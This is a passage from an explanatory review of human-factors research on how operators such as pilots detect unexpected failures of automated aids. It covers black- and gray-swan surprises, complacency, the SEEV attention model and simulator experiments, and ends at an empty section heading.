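# Black-Swan and Gray-Swan Failures of Automated Aids: Why Unexpected Errors Cost Operators More Than Expected Ones

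## Automated aids, their failures, and the black-swan and gray-swan distinction

An automated aid does part of a person's task, such as detecting, diagnosing, advising or acting, while that person, the operator, stays responsible for the result. Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and drivers work with such aids, many of which are right nearly all the time. For more than fifty years, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined what operators do when an aid is wrong. They often find that operators detect or handle the first failure less well than comparable later ones, a pattern called the first-failure effect.

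Two air traffic controllers might use the same conflict-detection aid, software that warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. One has seen it give several hundred correct warnings and has never seen it fail. Her colleague saw it miss a pair of aircraft yesterday. Both now face an identical failure, in which two aircraft converge and no warning comes, but only he knows of a reason to check the radar picture himself. Some researchers would call the failure a black swan for her, because she does not anticipate it, and a gray swan for him, because he knows it can happen even though it is uncommon.

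### What counts as a failure

Reliability is the share of uses in which an aid performs correctly. In his 2021 talk *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens writes it as r = 1 − p(f), where p(f) is the probability of a failure. An aid that errs once in 200 uses has a reliability of 0.995.

That number gives no hint of what the error looks like. An alarm can miss, which means that something is wrong and the alarm stays off, or it can give a false alarm. The designer trades one against the other by setting the threshold: a sensitive smoke detector misses few fires and reacts to a good deal of toast. An aid that recommends actions can give wrong advice, for instance a climb that takes an aircraft into the path of a third one, or it can give no advice where the operator has come to count on some. An aid that acts, such as an autopilot, can do the wrong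 thing or stop doing the right one. (Researchers also use "miss" for the operator. The miss rate of a group of operators is the share of events that they fail to detect.)

Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Wickens includes hardware faults, software faults, and cases in which the automation surprises an operator who misunderstands how it works. Other researchers exclude these last cases because the automation worked as designed and the error was the operator's. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) describes the concept's limits when the system is defined more broadly, and favours keeping several definitions in use. Wickens's broad definition is more useful for studying surprise, because an operator whose aircraft descends unexpectedly has much the same problem noticing it whether a valve stuck or a mode changed.

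### Complacency, automation bias, trust and dependence

Complacency means checking an aid less often than its possible failures warrant. Checking takes time from other work, so an operator who checks a very reliable aid only occasionally may be dividing attention sensibly, and may still be looking elsewhere when the aid fails. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless the researcher can say how much checking was warranted.

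Automation bias means following an aid's output without enough regard to other evidence. Wickens distinguishes it from complacency by what the operator neglects. A complacent operator stops watching the process that the aid is handling, while a biased operator follows the aid's recommendation without looking at the data behind it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Automation bias produces errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where the operator acts on a wrong prompt.

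Trust in an automated aid is an attitude, while dependence is how far behaviour relies on the aid. Wickens notes that the two are positively correlated, but often weakly. People who enjoy a task will do it themselves even if they trust the aid, and people under heavy workload or a supervisor's orders will use an aid they distrust. Excessive trust alone is therefore not enough to explain how operators respond when an aid fails. Trust questionnaires are easy to hand out, but they are a poor substitute for recording where operators look and what they do.

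### From Taleb's swans to the flight simulator

The swan terms come from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* (2007) is about rare events in history, finance and science. In the prologue, Taleb gives a Black Swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterward construct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb adds in a footnote that no event is a Black Swan for all observers, and gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

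In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) brought the terms "gray swan" and "black swan", which they credited to Taleb, into research on pilots. They wanted to predict how pilots would cope with unusual events under NextGen, the American programme for modernising the airspace. They distinguished gray swans, "somewhat surprising" events that people often respond to more slowly than expected ones, from black swans, truly surprising events that people may miss altogether.

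The credit is only half right. Taleb's *Glossary* (2007) has an entry for the "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, but it describes extreme events that people can take into account to some degree without being able to calculate them precisely. Its examples are earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes. Taleb's definition depends on how well anyone can model a class of large events, while the one used by Wickens and colleagues depends on how much an event surprises one pilot. That event can be quite small, such as a warning light on the instrument panel. Their definition drops extreme impact and explanation after the fact, but keeps the footnote's idea that the swan's colour depends on the observer.

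An engine failure is hardly a Black Swan in Taleb's sense, because every pilot knows that engines fail. It could still be one in the 2009 analysis. The researchers needed a rule for sorting published experiments and could not know what each pilot had expected, so they classified events by order. The first or only unusual event that a pilot met in an experiment was a black swan, and any later one was a gray swan. Most of these events, such as an aircraft or a radio tower in the line of travel or another vehicle on the runway, were not failures of automation.

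Later definitions focus more on automation and the individual user. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* calls black swans the "rare and unexpected failures of imperfect automation". In the 2021 talk, Wickens describes a very rare event that users do not think will happen, at least to them, such as an automation failure for someone who has never experienced one. If a failure is rare, nearly all users may never have experienced it. Suppose an aid fails at random, on average once in a thousand uses. After a hundred uses each, about 90% of its operators will never have seen it fail (0.999 to the power 100 is roughly 0.905). Those operators will have observed a reliability of 1, although the true reliability is 0.999.

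The position rule and the personal-history rule usually agree, but they can differ. A pilot might meet the failure of one system early in an experiment and the failure of a different system later. Wickens and colleagues give the later failure as an example of a gray swan, although the pilot may never have seen that system fail. If a veteran who has lived through a real engine failure meets one as the first event in a simulator, it is a black swan by position but not by personal history. Neither rule directly measures whether the operator anticipated the failure, which matters most. In another talk of the same year, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) put the relation more cautiously, saying that people respond especially poorly to the first failure because it is totally unexpected, and that it is "sometimes" a black swan.

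### Four things that come bundled in a first failure

When operators do worse on the first failure than on the second, at least four differences between the two occasions could be responsible.

An aid's first failure and a later one can differ in their position in the sequence, their rarity, the operator's expectations, and the time spent on the task. Before the first failure, the operator has had no practice in that setting at spotting or repairing one. Rarity can also differ sharply. If an aid fails on trials 180 and 190 of an experiment, the first failure follows 179 correct trials and the second only nine, so the operator has met failures at very different rates before each one. Expectations depend only loosely on experience. An operator who has read in the instructions that the aid is imperfect may expect a failure without having met one, while an operator who dismisses the first error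 as a fluke may not expect another. Finally, if the first failure comes on trial 20 and the second on trial 180, the operator is more practised by the second and probably also more tired, and practice and fatigue have opposite effects on performance.

An experimenter can partly separate the four factors. Time on task is held constant if the critical failure occurs at the same minute for everyone and only half of the participants encounter an earlier one. Rarity is still confounded with position, because that half has then seen two failures and the others only one. To isolate rarity, the experimenter can compare first failures that follow short and long runs of correct trials, though the long runs also take more time. Telling half of the operators beforehand that the aid can fail changes their beliefs without changing their history with the aid.

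Studying first failures is expensive because each participant can experience only one. A participant can provide hundreds of measurements of routine performance but only one of the response to a first failure. With a dozen participants per group, the result can change if a few happen to be looking in the right place when the aid fails.

Wickens and colleagues themselves also question whether the first failure belongs on the same scale as the others. It may change the operator's state of mind in kind, whereas a second failure only adjusts an estimate of how likely failure is. They suggest that the same change may occur when a pilot merely realises that the failure could happen. If so, an instructor could produce some of the effect of a real failure by explaining that it is possible.

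### Slow answers and missed events

An operator has to notice an unexpected event, diagnose it and respond to it, and surprise can delay each step. The controller without a warning must see that two aircraft are converging, understand that the aid has failed to report them, and choose a manoeuvre. Diagnosis and response can be very difficult because, according to Wickens, operators who have been letting the automation act lose track of the state of the system, and their skill at the tasks it took over decays. But noticing is the step that can fail outright. Wickens and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley of breakdowns in aviation situation awareness, which is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Most of the breakdowns in the study occurred at perception.

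For delay there is an old and well-tested formula. The Hick-Hyman law relates the time a person takes to respond to a signal to the signal's probability p:

RT = a + b · log₂(1/p)

Here a is the time needed to see the signal and make the movement, whatever the signal, and b is the extra time for each bit of information. The logarithm measures that information, so each time a signal's probability halves, it carries one more bit and takes b seconds longer to answer. Kaufman, Lamb and Walter, in *Prediction of choice reaction time from information of individual stimuli*, tabulate the bits for several sets of signals. With two signals, one appearing on 7/8 of trials and the other on 1/8, the common signal carries 0.19 bits and the rare one 3 bits. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit, values chosen only for illustration, the person answers the common signal in about 0.23 seconds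 and the rare one in 0.65.

Response time grows slowly as failures become rarer. With the same constants, operators take only about one second longer to respond to a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials than to one that occurs once in 10. (Wickens and colleagues write that responses slow "in inverse proportion" to probability, which taken literally would mean a hundredfold difference.) An extra second can matter on a motorway, but it would rarely matter to a controller who has two minutes to respond.

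The law also applies only to a person who is waiting for signals and answers each one. It gives no useful prediction for an event to which the operator assigns zero probability, since log₂(1/p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. Researchers report miss rates separately because a missed event has no response time. If half of a group of pilots react in three seconds and the other half never react, the mean response time is still three seconds, which hides the misses. In the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 50% of first surprises outside the window and 23% of later ones. There was no such gap for surprises on the instrument panel.

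The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in the Florida Everglades on 29 December 1972 is the standard example of a miss. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), the light that confirms a lowered nose wheel did not come on during the approach to Miami. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot. The captain and the first officer then worked on the jammed lamp fitting while the second officer went below to look at the wheel.

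About 288 seconds before impact, the aircraft lurched slightly downward. The captain was speaking to the second officer and may have pushed the control wheel as he turned, which would have been enough to switch off the altitude-hold function. Later one or both pilots reduced power, probably on purpose, to correct the airspeed, and the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chime sounded 94 seconds before impact to mark a 250-foot deviation from the selected altitude. Nobody commented on it or corrected the descent. With seven seconds left, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

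The NTSB found no malfunction in the aircraft except two burnt-out bulbs, so this was an automation failure only in the broad sense. Its investigators named the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and observed that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable. Yet the accident is poor evidence about the effect of expectation, because a crew that half expected the autopilot to disengage might also have missed the chime. The chime was brief, the pilots were looking at a lamp, and company procedures had barred crews from flying in the autopilot mode that the aircraft was in, so they had little experience of how light a touch could disturb it.

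## Pilots in the simulator: how often a first surprise is missed

Investigators could not repeat Flight 401's descent with a crew that expected trouble from the autopilot, but researchers can do something close to that in a flight simulator. Wickens and colleagues had planned to include accident reports in their 2009 analysis. However, in nearly all of the relevant accidents the pilots eventually noticed the problem, and the flight recorders gave little indication of when. They relied on published simulator experiments instead.

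One experiment of this kind contains few first surprises, so the team pooled the results of many. They could also check a computer model against these results. NASA was funding the model, which was meant to estimate how often pilots would overlook unexpected events in future cockpits.

### Which experiments went into the pool

*Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010), the full report on the project, describes a search that found more than 80 studies and kept 34. To qualify, a study had to use pilots who had received no training for the unexpected event and no hint that it might happen. The event also had to be rare (one per pilot or one per experimental condition), with a clear onset and a measurable response, such as a button press or a radio call. Of the 34 studies, 25 reported misses in enough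 detail for the journal article, although Gore and colleagues count 26. Wickens co-authored 13 of the 25, so the pool depends heavily on one research group's methods.

The team divided total misses by total events across studies, which gives large studies more weight. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, illustrate this with two imaginary studies. If pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in the other, the pooled miss rate is 31 of 55, or 56%. A simple average of the two rates would be 40%.

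The team compared conditions using chi-square tests, which measure how far the counts of missed and detected events differ from the counts expected if both conditions had the same miss rate. They accepted a 10% risk of a false positive (an alpha of .1) instead of the usual 5%, because the pool was small and the work exploratory. The main result would also pass a threshold of 0.1%.

A more serious weakness is that chi-square tests are reliable only if the events are independent, and these were not. One pilot could contribute several later events, and all the pilots in a study flew the same simulator and often faced the same event. The tests therefore understate the uncertainty.

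### First events and later ones

The counts below come from Gore and colleagues. First events are the black swans in the 2009 analysis, and later events are the gray swans.

| Events | First event missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94 of 195 (48%) | 181 of 625 (29%) |
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (50%) | 92 of 406 (23%) |
| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34 (41%) | 89 of 219 (41%) |
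| With a head-up display | 19 of 51 (37%) | 47 of 118 (40%) |
| Without a head-up display | 64 of 132 (48%) | 115 of 405 (28%) |

Pilots missed the first event outside the window more than twice as often as later ones. All of these events were visible to a pilot who was looking for them. The overall miss rate of 32% is high for trained pilots in a realistic simulator, even allowing for how rarely such events occur in real flights.

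Inside the cockpit the two rates were equal, which surprised Wickens and colleagues. They suspected that the studies behind the two figures differed in other ways. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots brought expectations from real flying, where a warning light is much more common than an aircraft blocking the runway. The first cockpit event in a simulator might then be a black swan only because it came first. This explanation is plausible, but the null result it addresses is based on 34 first events. Allowing for sampling error alone, the cockpit data are compatible with a first-event penalty or advantage of up to about 18 percentage points.

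The figures for location are also less settled than the table suggests. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, reports that pilots missed 55% of events outside the cockpit and 19% of those inside it. The journal article reports the opposite pattern, with 29% missed outside and 39% inside. The two papers evidently pooled different sets of events, and with so few studies, the choice of events can reverse an effect.

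Hooey and colleagues describe the gap between first and later events as the benefit of forewarning, and recommend reminding pilots of places where runway incursions or bird strikes are likely. Their data support this only weakly, because they excluded studies in which the experimenter trained or cued the pilots. The "forewarned" pilots were therefore mostly people who had already experienced an unexpected event, and being told about a hazard may or may not help a pilot as much as experiencing one.

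### Two displays that move the pilot's eyes

A head-up display projects flight data onto a transparent panel in the pilot's forward view, so the pilot can read them while looking outside. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) had eight airline pilots fly approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, some with a head-up display and some with conventional instruments. The researchers put an unexpected obstacle on the runway. On average, the pilots took longer to respond to it with the head-up display. They were also more likely to miss it, according to Wickens and colleagues, who note that the 1980 report contains no significance tests.

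Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, later combined all the studies they could find that compared the same information presented head-up and head-down. Head-up displays helped with most tasks. During final approach, they impaired the detection of events only when the events were entirely unexpected. The researchers attributed this to cognitive tunneling, in which a display absorbs so much attention that the pilot neglects the scene behind it.

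Contrary to expectation, the 2009 pool suggests that head-up displays do more harm on later events than on first ones. Pilots missed 40% of later events with a head-up display and 28% without one. They missed 37% of first events with the display and 48% without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. Pilots who had the display missed first events no more often than later ones.

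Wickens and colleagues attribute the lower miss rate among pilots with a head-up display to the makeup of the comparison group, which included many pilots using a different display that keeps the eyes down, rather than to any protection against surprise. The published counts make this plausible. According to the journal article, no study combined the two displays, so the 91 first events that pilots met while using the other display should all belong to the group of 132 without a head-up display. Removing them leaves 41 first events, of which pilots missed 14, or 34%. This is close to the 37% for pilots with a head-up display.

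The other display, the highway in the sky, draws the planned flight path in perspective as a tunnel or road for the pilot to steer along. In these studies it was nearly always on the instrument panel. It makes precise flying easier, and it holds the pilot's attention. Pilots using one missed 50 of 91 first events outside the window (55%), while pilots without one missed 19 of 58 (33%). The conference paper gives 26% for the second group, so the size of the effect depends on which studies are included, but the difference is above 20 points in both papers.

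### How much of the gap is due to expectation?

The highway display matters a great deal to the main result because researchers used it much more in first-event studies. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't estimate its size. Gore and colleagues publish enough counts for a rough estimate. They report misses for all outside events with and without the display, and separately for first events only, so subtraction gives the misses for the remaining events.

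| Outside events | First event missed | Other events missed |
|---|---|---|
| With a highway display | 50 of 91 (55%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |
| Without a highway display | 19 of 58 (33%) | 92 of 436 (21%) |

Pilots had a highway display for 61% of the first events and only 13% of the others. The overall gap between first and other events in this table is 24 points. It is 23 points among pilots who had the display and 12 among those who did not, with a weighted average of about 16. By this estimate, looking down at a highway display accounts for roughly a third of the apparent effect of surprise.

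The subtraction is crude because not every study reported the order of events, so some of the "other" events may not be later ones. Gore and colleagues also judged that there was too little data to test how the display and expectancy combine. The 12-point gap among pilots without the display is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. Still, pilots did worse on first events in both rows, so the display does not seem to explain the whole effect.

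Other differences between the studies could also distort the comparison, and the published counts are less useful for checking them. Pilots missed 20% of events while taxiing, 39% on approach and 47% in cruise. If taxiing experiments supplied a large share of the later events, some of the gap between first and later events would reflect the difference between taxiing and flying. An experiment that gave the same pilots comparable events in sequence would avoid much of this problem. Gore and colleagues found three such studies that measured response time. On average, pilots took 2.62 seconds to respond to the first event and 1.50 seconds to respond to later ones, but with three studies the difference was not statistically significant.

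Most of the events were hazards rather than failures of automation, so the pilots had no particular reason to think that a machine was monitoring the situation for them. By contrast, a controller whose conflict-detection aid stays silent has some reason to think that all is well. The pool is therefore a better measure of surprise in general than of surprise at an aid's failure.

Only two of the studies with response times directly address a failed aid. In these, pilots whose detection aid failed took 7.65 seconds to respond to an event, while pilots who had never had the aid took 5.05 seconds. Slower responses would be expected if pilots relied on the aid to detect events, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

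Faulty instructions come closer to an aid that gives wrong output. In four studies, pilots received erroneous clearances (permissions from air traffic control to follow a route or change altitude). Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the clearance arrived only as text over datalink, a digital link with the ground, and 38% when a voice repeated the message. These results can hardly be part of the first-versus-later comparison, because the clearance studies contain 285 misses and the whole comparison contains 275.

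A "miss" here means that the pilot did not respond, but some pilots in the clearance studies may have noticed the error and said nothing. A pilot who receives an odd but possible instruction in an experiment may follow it anyway, assuming that the experimenter intended it. Gore and colleagues raise this concern themselves. They had already dropped a large set of records from working air traffic controllers, because the controllers who did not respond to alerts had probably seen them and judged them to be false.

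There are two further reasons to doubt that the rates carry over to airliners. First, many of the pilots, especially in the highway-display studies, flew alone, while an airliner has two pilots who might notice a surprise. If each pilot missed half of all surprises and the two scanned independently, both would miss only a quarter. But they do not scan independently, because procedures give them different things to watch, so the true figure for a crew could be higher. Second, people may behave differently in a simulator, where they are in no physical danger. Gore and colleagues cite Newman and Anderson (1994), who noted that pilots in simulators failed to see intruding aircraft that pilots in real flight appeared to detect earlier.

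### A model of where the eye goes

The highway display may raise misses by drawing pilots' eyes down, and an earlier surprise may lower them by making pilots look outside more. Both effects might therefore depend on where pilots look, since a pilot usually has to look at or near an event to notice it. Wickens and colleagues tested this idea with a model of eye movements called SEEV, named after its four ingredients of salience, effort, expectancy and value.

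SEEV divides the pilot's view into areas, such as the window, the altimeter and the warning panel, and gives each a score for how attractive it is as the next place to look:

attractiveness = S − Ef + Ex + V

S is salience, how strongly an area's brightness, motion or colour attracts the eye. Ef is the effort of moving the eyes to the area from their current position. Ex is expectancy, which the modeller sets according to how often the area changes. V is value, the importance of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to it. The modeller can weight each term. The scores determine the odds of where the pilot looks next. If the area under the pilot's gaze and one other area both score 2, the gaze is equally likely to stay or to move.

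Gore and colleagues point out that an ideal observer would use only expectancy and value to decide where to look. Favoring bright or nearby things is useful only if the designer has made the important things bright and put them close by.

Because SEEV adds Ex and V, it predicts that a pilot will occasionally look where a black swan might appear, even when the pilot expects nothing there. Standard decision theory would multiply the two, and the area's attraction would then fall to zero, however much a surprise there might matter. In the runs that simulated a first surprise outside the window, the spot where the event would appear had an expectancy of zero and still received 3% of looking time. With an expectancy of 0.2, which stood for a later event, it received 4.5%.

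SEEV alone describes routine scanning. N-SEEV, in which the N is for "noticing", adds an event and records how long the gaze takes to reach it. Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues (2009), in *N-SEEV*, describe its output as the number of eye movements needed to fixate the new signal. For the 2009 test it worked as follows:

1. The modeller divided a drawing of a cockpit into 15 areas, including the view outside, and set the value and expectancy of each.
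2. The program moved a simulated gaze around the drawing at two fixations a second. (A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot.)
3. An event appeared during this scanning. In most runs it was a dull gray circle near the top of the window. The program worked out its salience by comparing pictures from before and after the change, and reduced it when the gaze was far away.
4. If the gaze reached the event within 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds, the program counted a detection. If not, it counted a miss.
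5. The program repeated this 1,000 times for each condition, and the share of misses was the predicted miss rate.

These runs had no separate term for effort. Gore and colleagues reasoned that the loss of salience with distance had much the same effect, and that effort does not strongly limit pilots' scanning.

A simplified calculation shows how a small change in scanning can produce a large change in misses. This is an illustration only, since in N-SEEV each fixation depends on the one before. Suppose that every fixation has the same independent chance q of landing on the event. The chance of missing it 15 times in a row is then

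miss rate = (1 − q)¹⁵

The miss rate is 46% if q is 5% and 21% if q is 10%. These are close to the pooled rates of 50% and 23% for first and later events outside the window, so an expectation that doubled the chance of each look would be enough to explain a difference of that size.

The model treats looking at an event as noticing it, although people sometimes look at things without registering them. It also could not represent how a head-up display's symbols mask what lies behind them, so Gore and colleagues left the head-up display out of the test.

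### How well the model fits

Wickens and colleagues compared the model with the pooled data on three contrasts. They simulated the highway display by raising the value and expectancy of the attitude indicator, the instrument on which the highway appears. This cut the share of time the simulated pilot spent looking outside from 20% to 10%. To simulate the location contrast, they moved the gray circle from the window to a spot low on the panel.

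| Event | Predicted miss rate | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, outside | 39% | 50% |
| Later, outside | 29% | 23% |
| First, outside, highway display | 41% | 55% |
| First, outside, no highway display | 28% | 33% |
| Later, inside the cockpit | 48% | 41% |

The team used the row for later outside events in two contrasts, one with first events and one with cockpit events, which gave six data points. Predicted and pooled rates correlated at .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the data, and four were within 7.

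Wickens and colleagues call this an adequate fit, given how varied the studies were, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. With six data points, a correlation must reach about .81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Counting the repeated point only once lowers the correlation to about .67 and raises the threshold to .88. Being within 14 percentage points is not very demanding either, because the pooled rates range only from 23% to 55%. Guessing 39% for every condition would be within 16 points each time. The better argument for the model is that it got the direction of all three effects right.

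The team also chose some of the settings knowing the results the model had to match. They tried an expectancy of 0.1 for later events, which gave a miss rate of 34%, but preferred 0.2 because it fitted better. They also tried cut-offs of 15 and 20 fixations and kept the one that fitted better. The conference paper fairly calls the whole exercise "postdictive". Gore and colleagues say, however, that they had fixed most of the parameters in earlier work on other data. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report in *NT-SEEV* that the scanning part of the model had predicted the distribution of attention in a Boeing 747 simulator with a correlation of .85. The correlations were above .95 for pilots' noticing of changes in the autopilot's mode indicators. The 15-fixation cut-off had first worked well on those noticing data.

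The table's predictions also call for caution because they depend on the modeller's judgments about the cockpit. The first and fourth rows both simulate a first surprise outside the window in a cockpit without a highway display, but the predictions are 39% and 28% because the modeller gave the instruments and the outside view different priorities in the two runs. This 11-point difference is slightly larger than the predicted effect of expectation, which is 10 points.

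### Why the model underestimated surprise

The model predicted that first events outside the window would have a miss rate 10 points higher than later ones. In the pooled data the difference was 27 points, or 2.7 times as much. (The corresponding ratios were about 1.7 for the highway display and 0.95 for location. The journal article has these two the wrong way round.)

Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations. First, highway displays were used unevenly, which would inflate the pooled difference without changing the predicted one. Second, they suggest that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, whereas the model treats a drop in expectancy from 0.2 to 0 like any other step. They point to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people do not weigh very small probabilities in proportion to their size. A model that dropped more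 steeply near zero would have fitted better.

The first explanation may be sufficient. Among pilots without a highway display, Gore and colleagues' counts gave a difference of 12 points between first and other outside events, which is close to the model's 10, so there may be no large discrepancy for a difference in kind to explain. But that group had so few first events that the data are also compatible with a true difference twice as large.

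To test whether events pilots had not considered differ in kind from those they thought unlikely, or only in degree, an experimenter would need several levels of low expectancy, not just first and later events. If misses rise steadily as pilots consider an event less likely, a difference of degree is enough to explain them. A sudden jump among pilots who had not considered the event at all would favour a difference in kind. The 2009 pool has only two groups of events, so it cannot be used for this test.

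Later tests have supported the model on other points. *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2011) checked a refined version against eye movements in a cockpit simulator and against an alert-detection experiment. The refined version correctly predicted how misses and response times changed with the alert's colour, its distance from the centre of gaze and the amount of flicker around it. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2017) reports that the models also performed well when people monitored several displays, with or without other tasks. These tests, by researchers who had helped to build the model, concern how visible a signal is and where people look. They make the model more credible as a guide to arranging displays than as a theory of first failures. Designers' tools have since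 used such models to help arrange displays.

NASA had wanted predictions for cockpits that did not yet exist. The journal article gives a predicted miss rate of 52% for a first surprise outside the window when the pilot must watch a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft. The rate rises to 83% if the pilot is also dealing with an engine failure, which the team simulated by narrowing the field of view. Both figures are for one pilot flying alone, and Gore and colleagues had no simulator data to check them against.

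## Watching an aid that almost never fails

Most of the surprises in the pooled simulator studies were hazards that no aid was supposed to catch. An operator with a reliable aid also has a reason to look elsewhere, because the aid seldom needs checking. According to the attention explanation, operators learn this and spend the time on other work, so they are usually looking at something else when the aid fails. This can happen even to operators who are neither lazy nor credulous.

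If this is right, operators should miss many failures when other tasks require them to look elsewhere and few when they have nothing else to do. They should also look less at aids that fail less, and the people who miss a failure should mostly be those who were not looking at the aid when it failed. The evidence on competing tasks is much better than the evidence on where people look.

### A simulated cockpit with three jobs

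Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did two tasks by hand, managing the fuel and a tracking task that needs continual small corrections. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants were supposed to catch any it missed.

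Reliability in these experiments was the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants it stayed either low or high throughout, and for others it switched between the two every 10 minutes. Participants completed four 30-minute sessions.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose aid had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose aid varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the aid's reliability.

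The monitoring-only result is the best evidence here for the attention explanation. It means that people could see and recognise the failures, so the misses in the three-job version probably came from competition between the jobs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, adds that simple practice does not cure complacency, as one would expect if the problem is dividing attention rather than a lack of skill. In the review's integrated model, complacency and automation bias arise from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, and this interaction changes over time. A person's tendency to trust machines might therefore do much more harm on a busy shift than on a quiet one.

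The contrast between constant and changing reliability fits the explanation less well, because the constant condition included aids that were always poor, and a poor aid ought to keep its operator alert. Change itself may help. An aid that gets worse in every other 10-minute period keeps reminding its operator to watch it, whereas people may settle into a routine with a steady aid, whether it is good or bad.

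### One failure instead of many

The aid in these experiments failed far too often to be kept in a real cockpit. To measure detection in every 10-minute block, an experimenter needs at least a few failures in each block, which adds up to dozens over four half-hour sessions. The participants also soon knew that the aid could fail. Nearly all of the failures they missed were therefore gray swans, so the results provide little direct evidence about how well people detect the first failure.

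The findings are just as worrying despite this objection. If people overlook failures they have seen many times, they may do even worse with an aid that has never failed. But they might instead do better, because people who have seen dozens of failures in a laboratory may stop caring about them, and a single failure might stand out more.

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman replied with an experiment in which the automation failed only once, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). They compared three groups in sessions of 30 minutes:

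| What the group did | Detection early and late in the session |
|---|---|
| Tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together | More participants detected the failure in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10 |
| Engine monitoring alone | Equally good in both periods |
| A simple visual vigilance task | More participants detected the failure in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10 |

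People doing all three flight tasks were also worse at catching the automation's single failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines without the aid. Molloy and Parasuraman concluded that people monitor automation inefficiently even when it fails only once. This answers the objection that the 1993 result depended on an aid that failed unrealistically often.

The comparison with manual control is hard to interpret because an operator without an aid has to deal with every malfunction, while one whose aid handles all but one has a single event to catch. People are worse at finding rare things whether or not a machine is helping them, so unless the experimenter makes the malfunctions equally rare in both conditions, rarity alone could produce some of the deficit in operators with the aid. This matters a great deal for a theory of complacency but hardly matters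 to a designer, because a good aid always makes the operator's own interventions rare.

Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo also studied aids that fail about as rarely as real ones. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One part of the work tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, and as reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Monitoring was also worse when the displays demanded more thought. In the dissertation behind the article, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), Bailey also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of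 it, monitored less well overall.

These correlations with trust do not show that trust causes poor monitoring. Higher reliability could separately raise trust and reduce checking. Someone who rarely checks will also see fewer failures and may trust the aid more as a result.

### Attention that fades with time

A rival explanation is the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people watching for rare signals to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. A failure after 25 minutes would then be harder to catch than one after five, even for an operator with no opinion about the aid.

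The simple vigilance task in the 1996 experiment produced this pattern. Its participants had no other tasks to watch, so divided visual attention cannot explain why fewer of them detected the late failure. Whatever caused that decline could also have caused the one in the group with three flight tasks.

But fading attention doesn't easily explain the results of the group that only monitored the engines, who watched for just as long and did equally well in both periods. Perhaps the engine display gave them enough to think about to stay alert, while the simple task bored them. Or their performance may have declined without the experiment detecting it. When the failure occurs only once, each participant's result is a yes or a no, and an experiment of ordinary size can easily miss a modest decline in such data.

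The 1993 experiments are harder to reconcile with this rival explanation. Participants whose automation had constant reliability did the same tasks for the same length of time as those whose automation varied in reliability, but they missed more failures. Time on task may have lowered detection in both groups, but it cannot account for the difference between them. Bailey also found that people's monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience with them. Tiredness within a single session does not easily explain a decline that continues over several sessions, although boredom with the whole experiment could also build up over that time.

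Both processes probably contribute. Comparing early and late failures cannot separate them, because a failure in the last 10 minutes follows both a longer watch and a longer run of correct performance by the aid. An experimenter could separate them by having everyone work for 30 minutes, some with the aid from the start and others with it only after 20 minutes of monitoring by hand. The aid would fail at minute 28 for everyone. If only time on watch matters, the two groups should do equally well. If people come to depend on the aid as it keeps working, those who had it from the start should do worse.

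### Three video feeds and two failures

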